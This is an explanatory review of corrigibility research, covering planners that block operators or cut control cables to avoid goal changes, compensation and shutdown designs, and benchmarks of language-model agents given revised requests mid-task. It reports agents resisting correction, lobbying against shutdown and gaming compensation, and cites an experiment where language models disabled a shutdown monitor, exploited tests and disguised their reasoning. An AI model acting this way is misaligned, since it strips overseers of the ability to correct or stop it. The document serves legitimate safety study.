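- The reward function gives no information about how the world will develop. If the operator chooses a new goal because a fire has broken out, the agent might provoke a change of goal to find out about the fire.
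- The reward depends only on the state of the world and not on which reward function is in force.

The claim that ignoring agents have no reason to influence their reward function depends only on the first and third of these. An ignoring agent can't use the information in a future goal, since it plans as though it will never observe that goal.

An agent with no reason to influence the console can still interfere with it as a side effect. The ignoring agent in the grid is corrected because the user stands in its way. If a shorter route led around the user, the agent would presumably take it and go on collecting rocks, just as the robot takes the shortcut through the cable. Everitt and colleagues explicitly leave side effects for later work. Their results also describe agents that plan perfectly, and the researchers call for experiments to check whether trained agents behave the same way.

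Sarsa and Q-learning, two common learning algorithms, may differ in whether they account for a change of goal. Sarsa updates an action's value using the action the agent actually takes next. If the agent has received a new goal by then, that next action may be useless for the old goal, which lowers the old-goal value of letting the change happen. Q-learning instead assumes that the action with the highest value will follow, so a later change of behaviour doesn't lower the value. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some versions of Sarsa naturally account for the change and that Q-learning doesn't. A developer who picks one of these algorithms could therefore be choosing, without realising it, whether the agent resists a change of goal or is indifferent to it.

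### Strotz's spendthrift

Economists studied a similar problem long before anyone built such agents. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether a person who makes the best possible plan today will still follow it tomorrow. His answer is that they generally won't, even if nothing unexpected happens. At time $\tau$, the person maximises

$$\Phi_\tau = \int_0^T \lambda(t-\tau)\, u[C(t), t]\, dt$$

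where $C(t)$ is consumption at time $t$, $u$ is the satisfaction it gives at that moment, and $\lambda$ is a weight that depends on how far away that moment is. As time passes, the weights shift and the best plan changes.

For example, suppose someone has 12 units of food for three days, and their satisfaction from a day's food is the logarithm of the amount. They give the current day a weight of 1 and each later day a weight of 1/2. With logarithms, the best plan divides the food in proportion to the weights, which gives 6, 3 and 3 units. On the second morning, 6 units are left. The second day now has a weight of 1 and the third 1/2, so the best division is 4 and 2. The person eats 6, 4 and 2 units, although on the first day they judged 6, 3 and 3 to be better.

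Strotz calls a person who doesn't recognise this inconsistency a spendthrift, and later economists call such a person naive. *Myopic Separability* describes the naive plan as one based on current preferences that ignores how next period's preferences may differ. Later economists call a person who does recognise the inconsistency sophisticated, and Strotz describes two strategies for such a person. One is precommitment, or removing the later choice, even if that means giving something up. In the example, the person would give up as much as 0.35 units of food on the first day to lock away the right amount for the third. The other is consistent planning, or choosing the best plan among those the person will actually follow.

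The planner that ignores the goal change is naive, and blocking the door is precommitment. The robot gives up 1 point to block the door and would give up almost 15.

If the robot cannot keep the operator out, it is left with consistent planning, which can cause problems of its own. Suppose the robot can run its sorting machine at double speed for five steps, after which the machine breaks for good. The naive planner expects 10 points from double speed and 20 from normal speed, so it runs the machine at normal speed. The sophisticated planner expects to lose its goal after step 5, so it counts only 5 points for normal speed and chooses double speed, which breaks the machine. The operator can then enter the new goal without resistance, but the robot may have no working machine with which to pursue it.

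Strotz's analysis also explains why Hibbard has to assume a constant discount factor. Plans stay consistent only if the weight has the form $\lambda(t) = k^t$, so that each further step of delay reduces it by the same proportion. With any other weights, an agent can disagree with its own future decisions even though its reward function never changes. It would then have a reason to restrict its future choices, or to rewrite the part of its program that will make them.

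The analogy is weaker on the question of which goal should prevail. Strotz compared a person over time to "an infinity of individuals" and found it hard to say which of them should decide. The question is easier for a robot because its operator intends the later goal to prevail.

### What the simulation has to contain

This theory may seem remote from the planners in use. A chess program simulates only chess moves, so its plans cannot involve its own power switch. A robot's simulator usually leaves out the operator, the console and the robot's own goal, so the planner cannot arrive at the 5 points for an open door.

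Ordinary tree search ignores how a new goal would change the robot's actions, even if its simulator includes the operator and the console. Suppose an MCTS planner correctly predicts that the operator will walk in and type a new goal. Its search still chooses the later simulated actions that score best by the present reward function, so it simulates the robot sorting parcels for another 15 steps and arrives at 20 points again. To arrive at 5, the simulation must also predict that the robot's own actions will change. A designer would have to make the goal part of the simulated state, and make the simulated actions after the change follow the new goal.

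However, learning can bring in the missing prediction without anyone programming it. Suppose the robot has been through many runs in which the operator came after step 5, and has learned a value estimate from the old-goal points that it actually earned. After five steps with the door open, those runs earned nothing more. In the few runs in which something happened to block the door, the robot earned another 15 points. A planner that simulates only five steps and adds this estimate gets

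$$5 + 0 = 5 \;\text{ with the door open,} \qquad 4 + 15 = 19 \;\text{ with the door blocked}$$

and blocks the door. Its simulator needs to include the door, but not the operator, the console or the goal. A learned model that predicts several steps ahead could have the same effect. In the LoCA tests, such models absorbed the agent's old behaviour into their predictions about the world, and they could absorb the effects of past goal changes in the same way.

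This approach requires experience of goal changes, and a robot whose goal changes only once has none beforehand. A model trained on video or text about many machines and their operators might not need such experience of its own, but it would have to apply what it had learned to the robot it controls. Everitt and colleagues assumed in 2016 that the agent knows how its actions will modify it, and they listed learning this as a problem for further research.

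Designers also have practical reasons to include the robot in its own model. Hibbard suggests that an agent's model of its environment should include its own implementation, so that it can evaluate changes to its hardware, such as extra computing power. A robot with such a model could also avoid damaging itself. But a better model doesn't by itself stop the robot from cutting the cable. A planner that ignores the goal change cuts the cable to take a shortcut because its score doesn't depend on whether the console works. If its designers add an accurate prediction of how the console will affect the robot's later behaviour, but still score plans by the present goal, the planner will cut the cable even when there is no shortcut.

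## Planners designed to accept a new goal

In the console example, a robot sorts parcels for 1 point per step over 20 steps, and an operator comes to replace its goal after step 5. A planner that predicts the change and scores all outcomes by its current goal calculates 5 points for leaving the door open and 19 for blocking it. Researchers have looked for ways to alter this calculation so that keeping the operator out no longer scores higher. Koen Holtman developed one of the most complete designs in three papers between 2019 and 2021.

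Researchers call an agent corrigible if it doesn't resist attempts by authorised people to change its goal. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced the term in *Corrigibility* (2015), with five requirements for an agent that has a shutdown button. Holtman's first paper, *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, restates them:

- The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent the press.
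- It has no incentive to cause the press.
- It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

It is hard to remove the incentive to prevent the press without creating an incentive to cause it.

### Compensating the planner

Holtman used a simulated car factory to show how exact the balance has to be. A planner that predicts everything perfectly runs the factory for 25 steps. In each step it can build 10 petrol cars, worth 2 points each, or 10 electric cars, worth 1 point each. After step 6 people press a button, and from then on the planner loses 2 points for each petrol car it builds. The planner can instead build 9 petrol cars in a step and use the remaining resources to lobby for the button to be pressed earlier or later.

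Holtman tried seven different rewards for electric cars built after the button press. The planner lobbied at every value except 2 points. At 1.5 points it lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one. A designer would have to find the right value before switching the planner on. If people chose the value when they pressed the button, the planner could lobby to influence that choice as well.

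Stuart Armstrong's solution, utility indifference, is to have the planner calculate the right compensation at the moment of the change:

$$V_{\text{old}} - V_{\text{new}}$$

Here $V_{\text{old}}$ is what the planner could still have earned if it had kept its old goal, and $V_{\text{new}}$ is what it can earn under the new one. In the console example, suppose the new goal pays $y$ points per step. With the door open, the planner expects

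$$5 + 15y + (15 - 15y) = 20$$

If the new work earns the planner no points, the compensation is 15 points. If it earns 3 points per step, the planner has to give up 30. In both cases leaving the door open is worth 20 points and blocking it is worth 19, so the planner leaves it open. It also gains nothing by fetching the operator early, because this takes a step and leaves it with 19.

The planner's behaviour depends on exactly how $V_{\text{old}}$ is defined. Soares and colleagues examined a version that uses the expected value of the old goal *given that nobody presses the button*. Holtman tested a version of this formula by offering the planner a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of winning, which would let it build 20 cars in one step. If it lost, it built none, and a mechanical arm pressed the button. The gamble produces 6 cars on average, compared with 10 from ordinary work, but the planner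 took it anyway. The button stays unpressed only if the planner wins, so the formula compensated a losing planner as though it had won.

Holtman's formula calculates $V_{\text{old}}$ from the situation the planner is in when the button is pressed. With this formula, the planner gambled only if its chance of winning was at least even. But the planner could still cause a press, because building the arm carried no penalty and the arm pressed the button whenever the planner lost.

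### A terminal for new reward functions

Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, replaced the button with a terminal through which people can upload any reward function while the planner runs. The uploaded function is the "payload". A second function, the "container", stays the same for the planner's whole life and determines how it uses the payload. For a step from state $s$ to state $s'$, the container gives the reward

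$$R(s,s') = \begin{cases} i(x,x') & \text{if } i = p \\ i(x,x') + V_p(s) - V_i(s) & \text{if } i \ne p \end{cases}$$

where $i$ is the current payload, $p$ is the payload one step earlier, and $x$ and $x'$ describe everything else in the world before and after the step. $V_p(s)$ is the total discounted reward the planner could earn from state $s$ if it kept the payload $p$ for ever, and $V_i(s)$ is the same for $i$. The two payloads differ only in the step after an upload, so the planner receives compensation once per upload.

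From that step on, the planner can earn $V_i(s)$ by pursuing the new goal. Adding compensation of $V_p(s) - V_i(s)$ brings the total to $V_p(s)$, which is what the planner would have expected without the upload. The compensation doesn't distort the planner's later behaviour, because it depends only on the state at the time of the upload.

Holtman proves two properties. First, in every state the planner takes the same action as a planner whose current payload can never change, provided the terminal reports the previous payload correctly. Second, the planner's actions don't depend on who or what controls future uploads. The second property also requires that nothing else in the world responds directly to the payload signals inside the planner's computer. People may respond to what the planner does, but no sensor may read its goal.

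The first paper shows what can happen without this shielding. Suppose the new goal in the console example gives 1 point per step, so the compensation is 15 − 15 = 0. The robot builds a device that slows down its own machinery whenever it detects a planner with only the new goal in memory. The real robot also has the compensation rule in memory, so the device never switches on. But to calculate $V_{\text{new}}$, the robot simulates a planner with only the new goal, and in that simulation the device does switch on. If this lowers $V_{\text{new}}$ to 5, the compensation rises to 10, and the robot expects 5 + 15 + 10 = 30 points instead of 20. In Holtman's simulations, the planner did build such a device when it could, and then lobbied for an earlier press. Holtman removed this incentive by keeping the complete reward function in the simulated planner's memory and changing only how that planner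 uses it.

The terminal can't change the container, and the planner has a reason to protect it. In one simulation, the planner gave up its compensation rule only when offered at least six extra petrol cars, after which it began to lobby. A penalty of 10,000 points for any change to its reward function raised that minimum to 5,006 cars. This resistance is useful against saboteurs, but an operator who found a mistake in the compensation rule might meet it too.

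### What the car factory simulations found

The 2020 paper uses the factory again and varies the planner's lobbying power, which is the number of steps by which one lobbying action delays the upload. With a lobbying power of 1, the planner gives up one petrol car, worth 2 points, each time it lobbies, and gains an extra step in which the factory earns about 20 points instead of 10. Without compensation, the planner lobbied whenever it had any lobbying power. If that power was high enough, the people never uploaded the new function.

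With compensation, the planner did not lobby at any of the eight levels tested. Ignoring discounting, it could have earned 380 points from petrol cars in the 19 steps after the upload, and can now earn 190 from electric cars. Compensation gives it the 190-point difference, so it would gain nothing from a delay.

However, the planner also stops preparing for a change it can predict. When Holtman allowed it to expand petrol production in step 6, it stopped work so it could build new machinery, although the new goal arrived immediately afterward and it never used the machinery. In another test, the equipment for electric cars was going to break at step 10 unless the planner serviced it at step 3. The planner didn't service it, switched to electric cars when told to, and stood idle once the equipment broke. Holtman calls this "bureaucratic blindness" and compares it to a government agency that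 applies its current policy until the day a new one takes effect.

The remedy is a large penalty for losing any ability on a list, such as the ability to build electric cars. People have to decide in advance which abilities a future goal might need. But ignoring a future change of goal can also protect equipment. Unlike Strotz's sophisticated planner, the compensated planner has no reason to wear out its sorting machine before the operator arrives, because it values the machine as though it will sort parcels for all 20 steps.

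Another simulation exposed a more serious problem. Holtman added a rule that if the planner kept building petrol cars for three steps after the upload, the people would attack the factory and destroy its petrol equipment. The planner obeys uploads, so this attack never happens. But $V_{\text{old}}$ describes a planner that keeps its old goal, and that imagined planner does get attacked. This made the compensation too small, so the real planner lobbied when its lobbying power was between 0.4 and 0.8. With more power it did not lobby, presumably because the imagined planner could hold off the attack by lobbying.

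The same thing could happen at the console. Suppose the robot predicts that if an operator types in a new goal and sees the robot still sorting parcels, the operator will cut the power three steps later. $V_{\text{old}}$ is then 3 instead of 15. Leaving the door open is worth 5 + 3 = 8 points and blocking it is worth 19, so the robot blocks it. This is consistent with Holtman's proof, because a robot whose goal could never change would also keep this operator out.

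These simulations also help in judging the claim in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* that its agent meets all five requirements. Holtman formally proves that the agent obeys the button and otherwise pursues its normal goal. For the requirements about preventing or causing the button press, he relies on physical design measures. He also expects, but doesn't prove, that advanced agents will prefer to build agents that they can stop. In a later version, he acknowledges that an agent can meet every requirement and still lobby for other reasons.

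### Planning as though the goal will last

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes a simpler agent that chooses exactly the same actions without a compensation term. The agent plans in an imagined world where it keeps its current reward function whatever happens later at the terminal. This world is deliberately different from the one the agent expects.

Suppose the planner can either make 10 paperclips or enter a reward function at the terminal that gives $10^{10000}$ points per step. If it scored each step by the function in force at that step, it would take over the terminal. Even a 1 per cent chance of winning a fight with the people guarding the terminal would be worth the risk. But in the imagined world, entering a new function at the terminal adds nothing to the score, so the planner makes paperclips.

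This is the ignoring agent of Everitt and colleagues. Ordinary tree search already plans this way, so an online planner may need no extra mechanism, as long as its designer keeps the effects of past goal changes out of what it learns.

Holtman's learning agent, from the 2020 paper, learns only to predict the next state from the current state and action, without using the terminal signal. It then plans a fixed number of steps ahead and assigns no value to anything later. The agent is therefore indifferent to control of the terminal from the moment it starts running, even if its predictions are still poor. But it can't use a learned value estimate to pursue rewards beyond its planning horizon.

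*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies how interruptions affect what an agent learns. For example, suppose a robot earns 10 points for work in room A and 7 in room B, but in room A people stop it half the time before it has earned anything. If it learns from what it earns, room A is worth only 5 points, and the robot starts to avoid the room where people stop it. If it learns what each room would have been worth without the interruptions, it keeps going to room A. As Holtman recounts, Orseau and Armstrong showed that a suitably built agent can lose this kind of bias over time. Their method corrects what the agent learns from an interruption, whereas utility indifference corrects the reward it expects.

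### A free way to refuse

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, removes the incentive to block the door by giving the planner a cheaper way to keep its goal. Every action comes in two versions, one that accepts any update sent while the planner carries it out and one that refuses. Refusing is free, so the planner has no reason to spend a step on the door. The designer then replaces the original goal $G$ with the reward

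$$R_C(s,a) = Q_G(s, a_{\text{refuse}}) + \delta \cdot [\text{accept}]$$

where $Q_G(s, a_{\text{refuse}})$ is the long-term value of the action under $G$ if the planner refuses updates. The square brackets stand for 1 if the planner accepts and 0 if it refuses, and $\delta$ is a small bonus. The planner maximises only this immediate reward, which already includes the long-term value of the action.

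In the console example, leaving the door open and refusing the update is worth 20 points under the old goal, and blocking the door is worth 19. If the planner accepts the update, the new reward is $20 + \delta$ for leaving the door open and $19 + \delta$ for blocking it. The planner therefore leaves the door open and accepts the new goal. It receives the reward as soon as it chooses an action, before carrying it out, so it can't raise that reward by tampering with its goal afterwards.

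Hudson proves that this works for every goal that doesn't itself reward having a particular goal. The planner performs as well as the original until the first update signal, if the same action has the same consequences whatever goal the planner has. Hudson also argues that Orseau and Armstrong's policy can't be used if the agent's description of the world includes the agent itself or the shutdown signal, and sees a similar difficulty in Holtman's design. The criticism of Holtman seems too broad, because Holtman's model does include the terminal signals and requires only that the rest of the world not respond to them directly.

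In one of Hudson's experiments, an agent in a small grid had to disable an unauthorised shutdown signal but accept an authorised one. With the transformation it usually did both, while agents trained by the other methods almost never did. In another experiment, an agent collected fruit and received a goal update when it picked unripe fruit under supervision. A large reward for accepting updates worked nearly as well as the transformation, but it gave the agent an incentive to cause updates, so the agent often ignored ripe fruit beside it to seek one out.

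Hudson also tested three language models on programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The models were told that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed a plan to do so. When their instructions mentioned a way to disable the monitor, they used it in 73 per cent of cases on average. When the instructions described the transformed goal instead, they used it in 1 per cent, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17 per cent to 0.1 per cent. They still tried to exploit the tests about 92 per cent of the time. The models were only given a description of the goal, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on the transformed reward would have the same effect.

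### Why the planner still cuts the cable

In the console example, the robot can earn one extra point by taking a shortcut that cuts the cable to the console. The designs ensure that the planner accepts a new goal if one arrives, but they don't stop the robot from cutting the cable.

| Planner | Door open | Door blocked | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresees the change, scores by the present goal | 5 | 19 | 21 |
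| Utility indifference, including Holtman's agents | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| Hudson's transformation, accepting updates | 20 + δ | 19 + δ | 21 + δ |

An indifferent planner has no reason to prevent a goal change, but it also has no reason to keep the change possible. Holtman's proof requires the robot to take the shortcut, because a robot whose goal could never change would take it. Under Hudson's definition, a planner is corrigible if a guarantee that its goal will persist wouldn't change its best actions. The robot meets this definition because the shortcut is best with or without the guarantee. Orseau and Armstrong's method doesn't help either, because it corrects only for interruptions, and none occurs here.

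Both Holtman and Hudson recognise the problem. Holtman makes the planner indifferent to the terminal's digital signal but not to the physical terminal, which the planner might dismantle for spare parts. In a simulation, the planner could press or disable its button as a side effect of building cars. It left the button alone if pressing or disabling it reduced production by 1 per cent, was indifferent if production stayed the same, and pressed or disabled it if production rose by 1 per cent. The cable shortcut raises the robot's score by 5 per cent.

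Holtman's main answer is to make interference inefficient for the planner. The designers should put the terminal far from the factory and provide spare parts and scrap metal closer to the planner's work. Hudson similarly advises that disrupting the update channel should always leave the planner at least slightly worse off. For the robot, rerouting the cable away from the shortcut would be enough, but the designers would have to notice every place where the planner's work might bring the robot near the cable.

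Another of Holtman's measures is a safety zone with a penalty for entering it. In the 2020 design, sensors watch the five metres around the planner's computer. A penalty of 2 points would lower the value of the cable shortcut to 19. But the penalty is part of the payload, so people must include it in every new reward function they upload. If the penalty is too large, the planner may spend all its resources on guarding the zone. The penalty also works only if the planner expects to incur it. Holtman imagines a robot painted with pink polka dots. The planner has never seen such a robot enter the zone, so it wrongly expects the sensors to miss the robot.

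Holtman also suggests that the operators regularly send a signed message permitting the planner to continue with its current goal. If the messages stop, the planner treats this as a press of the button. An indifferent robot would still take the shortcut, because it would be compensated for having to stop and so would still expect 21 points. But cutting the cable would now stop the robot instead of leaving it running beyond the operators' control.

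### Uncertainty about the goal

A planner has a reason to protect the cable that carries the operator's commands if it expects to learn something useful from the operator. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues developed this idea in *The Off-Switch Game*, first released in 2016. Their robot tries to do what a person wants but isn't sure what that is, so it takes a request to switch off as a sign that its plan was probably wrong.

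Suppose the robot believes that its last 15 steps of sorting are worth 15 points to the operator with a probability of 0.6 and −30 points with a probability of 0.4. The operator knows which is true and will stop the robot in the bad case. With the console working, the robot expects

$$0.6 \times 15 + 0.4 \times 0 = 9$$

If it cuts the cable, it has to decide for itself. Sorting is worth 9 − 12 = −3 on average, so it would stop and earn 0, plus 1 point for the shortcut. The robot therefore leaves the cable intact. More generally, if $U$ is the unknown value of the robot's plan and the operator judges it correctly,

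$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$$

so letting the operator decide is never worse for the robot than deciding by itself, as long as consulting the operator costs nothing.

This argument depends on the robot's initial beliefs, or prior. Suppose the robot gives the bad case a probability of only 1 per cent. With the console working, it expects 14.85 points. If it cuts the cable and keeps sorting, it expects 14.55 plus 1 for the shortcut, or 15.55, so it cuts the cable. In this example, the robot protects the cable only if it gives the bad case a probability above 1 in 30. If the bad case is true, the robot needs correction because it is overconfident, and the same overconfidence leaves it with no reason to allow correction.

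The operator may also make mistakes. Hudson notes that later work found a robot may not always accept shutdown when information is incomplete. He also objects that the robot must already be trying to serve the operator's interests, which is an unsolved problem, whereas the corrigibility transformation works with almost any goal.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an agent with a settled goal will treat human override as harmful to that goal, whatever the goal is, but accepts that uncertainty about the goal can reverse this. It conjectures, without proof, that real systems will usually have settled goals. It also cites Paul Christiano's opposing argument that training which rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown could make corrigibility stable. No result has yet resolved this disagreement.

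### Designs that make shutdown the goal

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes a system whose main goal is to be switched off. It starts in an inner box that keeps it from reaching its off switch, so it does useful work as a secondary goal. If it becomes capable enough to escape this box, it switches itself off before it can escape a stronger outer box and do harm.

Conitzer gives an informal theorem that nobody will ever create a dangerous system under this scheme. It assumes that for every dangerous level of capability, a lower level is enough to escape from the inner box. It also assumes that capabilities don't jump past this lower level, that the system correctly pursues shutdown, and that people don't press ahead after a shutdown. The conclusion depends mostly on these assumptions, particularly the one about people.

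A system of this kind has a reason to keep its off switch working, but it also tries to cause its own shutdown, which violates a requirement set by Soares and colleagues. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* drops that requirement because encouraging shutdown may be desirable if the agent's actions would otherwise lead to a catastrophe. However, Conitzer's goal concerns only shutdown, so it gives a firefighting robot no particular reason to accept a new goal of rescuing casualties.

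*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to govern AI agents, also discusses a design by Benavoli that ranks shutdown strictly above the task, so no amount of task reward can outweigh it. The design works only if the surrounding infrastructure can handle the switch to a safe state. The study concludes that regulators can't rely on a stop mechanism inside the agent and should require external controls that work without the agent's cooperation. For the robot in the console example, one such control could be a steel pipe around the cable.

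## Language-model agents whose instructions change mid-task

Holtman's and Hudson's designs change a planner's reward function, but many agents now in use run without one. A language model chooses their actions, and their goal is a request in ordinary words, such as "find a daytime flight to Los Angeles." A user can change this goal by typing another sentence, but the old request and a record of the work done for it usually stay in the text that the model reads before each action.

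### Replanning after every step

*Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a web agent made of two language models, a planner and an executor. The planner breaks the user's request into a few steps, and the executor turns each step into clicks and typing. After every action, the planner writes a new plan based on the request, the current page, and the earlier plans and actions.

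Suppose a user asks the agent to follow the top contributor to a software project. The first plan can't name this person, so it only includes a step for finding them. Once the executor has opened the list of contributors, the planner puts the name into the next plan. The agent needs no separate memory, because each plan includes what the agent has found so far.

Erdogan and colleagues tested the agent on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on websites that include a shop, a forum and a map. Replanning raised the success rate from 43.63 to 53.94 per cent, a gain of 17 tasks. They also trained the replanning version on extra examples of revised plans, which may account for some of the gain. The success rate rose to 57.58 per cent when both models wrote out their reasoning before each plan or action.

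The user's request never changed during these tests. Replanning helped the agent deal with surprises on a web page, and the agent can see those as soon as the page loads. A change of goal does not alter the page, so the agent can learn of the new goal only from a message.

### A goal among old plans

A language-model agent reads its context, all the text it currently receives as input, and writes a plan that seems to fit. Unlike an MCTS planner, the agent has no separate reward function to replace.

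Suppose the user now wants to follow the project's newest contributor instead. The context contains both requests, several plans that name the top contributor, and a record of the agent opening that person's profile. The old plans are a little like the scores left in a search tree, but no formula connects them to the goal. A program therefore can't rescore them, and the model has to work out which parts of the text still apply.

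Other leftovers from the old request are outside the context. A filter that the agent set may still be active on the page, and an item it chose may still be in the shopping basket. Deleting the old text doesn't undo either.

The new request also has to reach the agent in time. According to *Revisable by Design* (2026), current agents take a request and then plan, act and observe in a closed loop, so the user regains control only when the agent finishes or fails. The paper proposes an open two-way channel that lets the user watch the agent work and revise the request without stopping it.

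### Customers who move on to another request

*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) tested customer-service agents on 315 tasks in banking, retail and air travel. A simulated customer works through a list of goals that the agent can't see. In one task, the customer asks the bank to unlock a card and then wants to dispute a $149.99 charge.

The researchers counted an agent as having recovered from a change if it acknowledged the new goal and didn't transfer the customer to a human. They also gave each task a score, with partial credit for correct actions, useful information and following the rules. The table shows the results, in per cent, on the newly written tasks in two of the three areas.

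| Model | Airline, recovered | Airline, task score | Retail, recovered | Retail, task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.2 | 59.5 | 88.0 | 50.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.2 | 69.9 | 89.5 | 79.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.6 | 40.0 | 53.5 | 51.3 |

On the airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered most often, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the higher task score. Acknowledging a new goal is easier than achieving it, so the recovery rate overstates how well the agents adapted. On the retail tasks, the benchmark classed 89 per cent of GPT-4o's tool calls as redundant, mostly because it repeated the same lookups.

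Many of these changes resemble a queue of goals more than a replacement, because the customer often moves on to a new request only after the agent has helped with the first. The recovery rates also need some caution, because the paper gives the rate for one type of customer as 75.6 per cent in a table and 92.2 per cent in the text. All three models are now old, so the results are mainly useful for showing that recovery and success do not always occur together.

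### Corrections that arrive during reasoning

Many newer models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and some chat programs let the user interrupt it. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) tested how well models handle a correction during this reasoning. They altered a maths or programming problem, let the model start on the altered version, and then inserted an update that restored the original. In one problem, a jury awards each band a score from 0 to $y$, and the update changes the lowest score to 1. A model that ignores an update like this will get the wrong answer.

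Accuracy fell by up to 60 per cent when the update came late. When it came 30 per cent of the way through the reasoning, about 80 per cent of the resulting errors involved what the researchers call self-doubt. The model questioned whether the update was right and went on solving the old problem, although it had been instructed to expect updates.

To reduce this doubt, Wu and colleagues added a few sentences after the update in which the model appeared to state that it had verified the update came from the user. This eliminated the loss of accuracy on the two easier sets of maths problems and reduced it on the harder maths and the programming problems. But the model hadn't verified anything, so it would presumably also accept an update from anyone else who could insert the same sentences.

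The model could sometimes take in a late update without starting again. With the added sentences, GPT-OSS-20B needed at most 10 per cent more reasoning than usual on the programming problems, and its accuracy hardly depended on when the update arrived.

The main results come from three fairly small models whose weights are public. The researchers couldn't run the same test on closed models, because the providers don't let outsiders insert text into the middle of a model's reasoning.

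### Interruptions on websites

A web agent has to correct its earlier actions as well as its reasoning. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted six models during WebArena-Lite tasks, usually at 60 per cent of the length of an uninterrupted run. The new message added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a detail.

Claude Opus 4.5 did best, completing 55 per cent of the tasks after an added requirement and 54 per cent after a correction. For all six models, most successes came within about ten actions of the message, and allowing more actions helped little.

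One agent was comparing the walking and driving times to a university when the user told it to start from Randyland instead. It acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the map's search form, so it reported times for the wrong route. In a successful run, the agent changed the starting point and had the map calculate the route again.

Zou and colleagues compared the interrupted agents with agents that never received the message. When the message was a correction, agents without it almost always failed, so the interrupted agents clearly used it. But this comparison doesn't show how many tasks the interrupted agents would have completed with the right request from the start. Their failures may be due to the interruption or to the difficulty of the tasks.

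*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares requests that change during a conversation, before the agent acts, with the same final tasks given in a single message. Across eight models, the rate of fully correct solutions was significantly lower when the model had to work out the task from the changing conversation. In another test, the average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the conversations contained more requirements that the user had replaced or withdrawn. The agent had no half-finished work to undo, so outdated text can evidently lower performance by itself.

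### Five current models and a revised request

*DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the most recent test, has 181 web tasks in which the user adds a requirement, replaces one, or replaces one only if a condition holds. For example, a user who wanted a daytime flight might accept an overnight one if daytime flights cost over $150 more. A revision arrives when the agent reaches a certain stage of the task, such as seeing the first search results, so that different agents receive it at comparable moments.

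| Model | Tasks fully completed (%) | Average share of requirements met (%) | Suitable response just after a revision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.1 | 69.8 | 66.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42.5 | 73.5 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 39.2 | 60.4 | 68.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36.5 | 68.1 | 68.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 28.2 | 59.8 | 68.8 |

The models respond about equally well just after a revision but differ widely in how many tasks they complete. A good first response doesn't guarantee that an agent will meet the revised requirements. Claude Opus 5.5 met 68 per cent of them after a suitable first response and 63 per cent after an unsuitable one. In one run, an agent correctly worked out that the user's condition now allowed a cheaper option, but then chose a more expensive one.

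The ranking is less certain. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also helped to build the tasks and judged the results, which may have favoured its own runs. If an agent stops before the next stage, it never receives the revision, but the benchmark still counts the revised requirement as unmet.

The revisions may not have caused most of the failures behind the low completion rates. For 30 tasks with added requirements, the researchers also tested the agents with the full request given at the start. Agents scored higher when the requirements were given gradually in 32 per cent of the comparisons and lower in 28 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 did worse with gradual requirements and GPT-6.1 Sol did better. The comparison doesn't include replaced requirements, which are probably harder because the old text contradicts the new.

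### Rewriting the request or starting again

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also compared ways of handling a revision, using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on a subset of the tasks. They could rewrite all the instructions so far as one up-to-date request, clear the agent's history, or clear the history and reset the browser.

| What happens at each revision | Average share of requirements met (%) | Actions |
|---|---|---|
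| Nothing, the agent continues | 64.7 | 50.3 |
| Rewrite the request | 71.8 | 44.9 |
| Clear the history | 64.8 | 53.6 |
| Clear the history and rewrite | 66.3 | 52.8 |
| Reset the browser | 58.6 | 59.7 |
| Reset the browser and rewrite | 52.5 | 61.5 |

Clearing a search tree can save an MCTS planner hundreds of simulations after a goal change, but clearing the agent's history made almost no difference here, presumably because it removed useful facts about the website along with outdated plans. The best method left the history and browser unchanged and only clarified what the user now wanted.

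Resetting the browser did harm because it discarded work that was still useful. The replacements in these tasks change preferences such as colour or price, never the main object of the search, so a page of search results often remains relevant. If the user had switched from a flight to a hotel, the agent would have lost much less by starting again.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues had a similar result with StateForge, a method that keeps an explicit list of the current requirements. It raised the average score from 0.367 to 0.467, so it solved only part of the problem.

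Rewriting the instructions as one combined request risks losing a safety limit. Suppose a user tells a shopping agent never to pay without asking, then changes the product three times. The person or model writing the combined request has to copy the limit each time. A model could easily drop it, as GPT-4 dropped the requirement to keep the drawer open.

### Switching goals and switching back

A user may also want an agent to follow a second goal for a while and then return to the first. An agent that fails to return shows goal drift, a gradual departure from the goal in its instructions.

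Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tested a mid-task change of goal with an agent that ran a simulated investment fund. The agent's main goal was to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio, but its instructions told it to maximise profits until the fund reached a certain size and then switch to the main goal. It had to check the fund's size and recognise when to switch by itself. The instructions also told it to sell its high-emission shares at that point.

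The researchers measured drift in two ways. One is whether the agent's purchases after the switch serve the main goal. The other is whether it keeps shares that it bought for the temporary goal:

$$GD_{\text{inaction}} = \max(\psi_e - \psi_b,\; 0)$$

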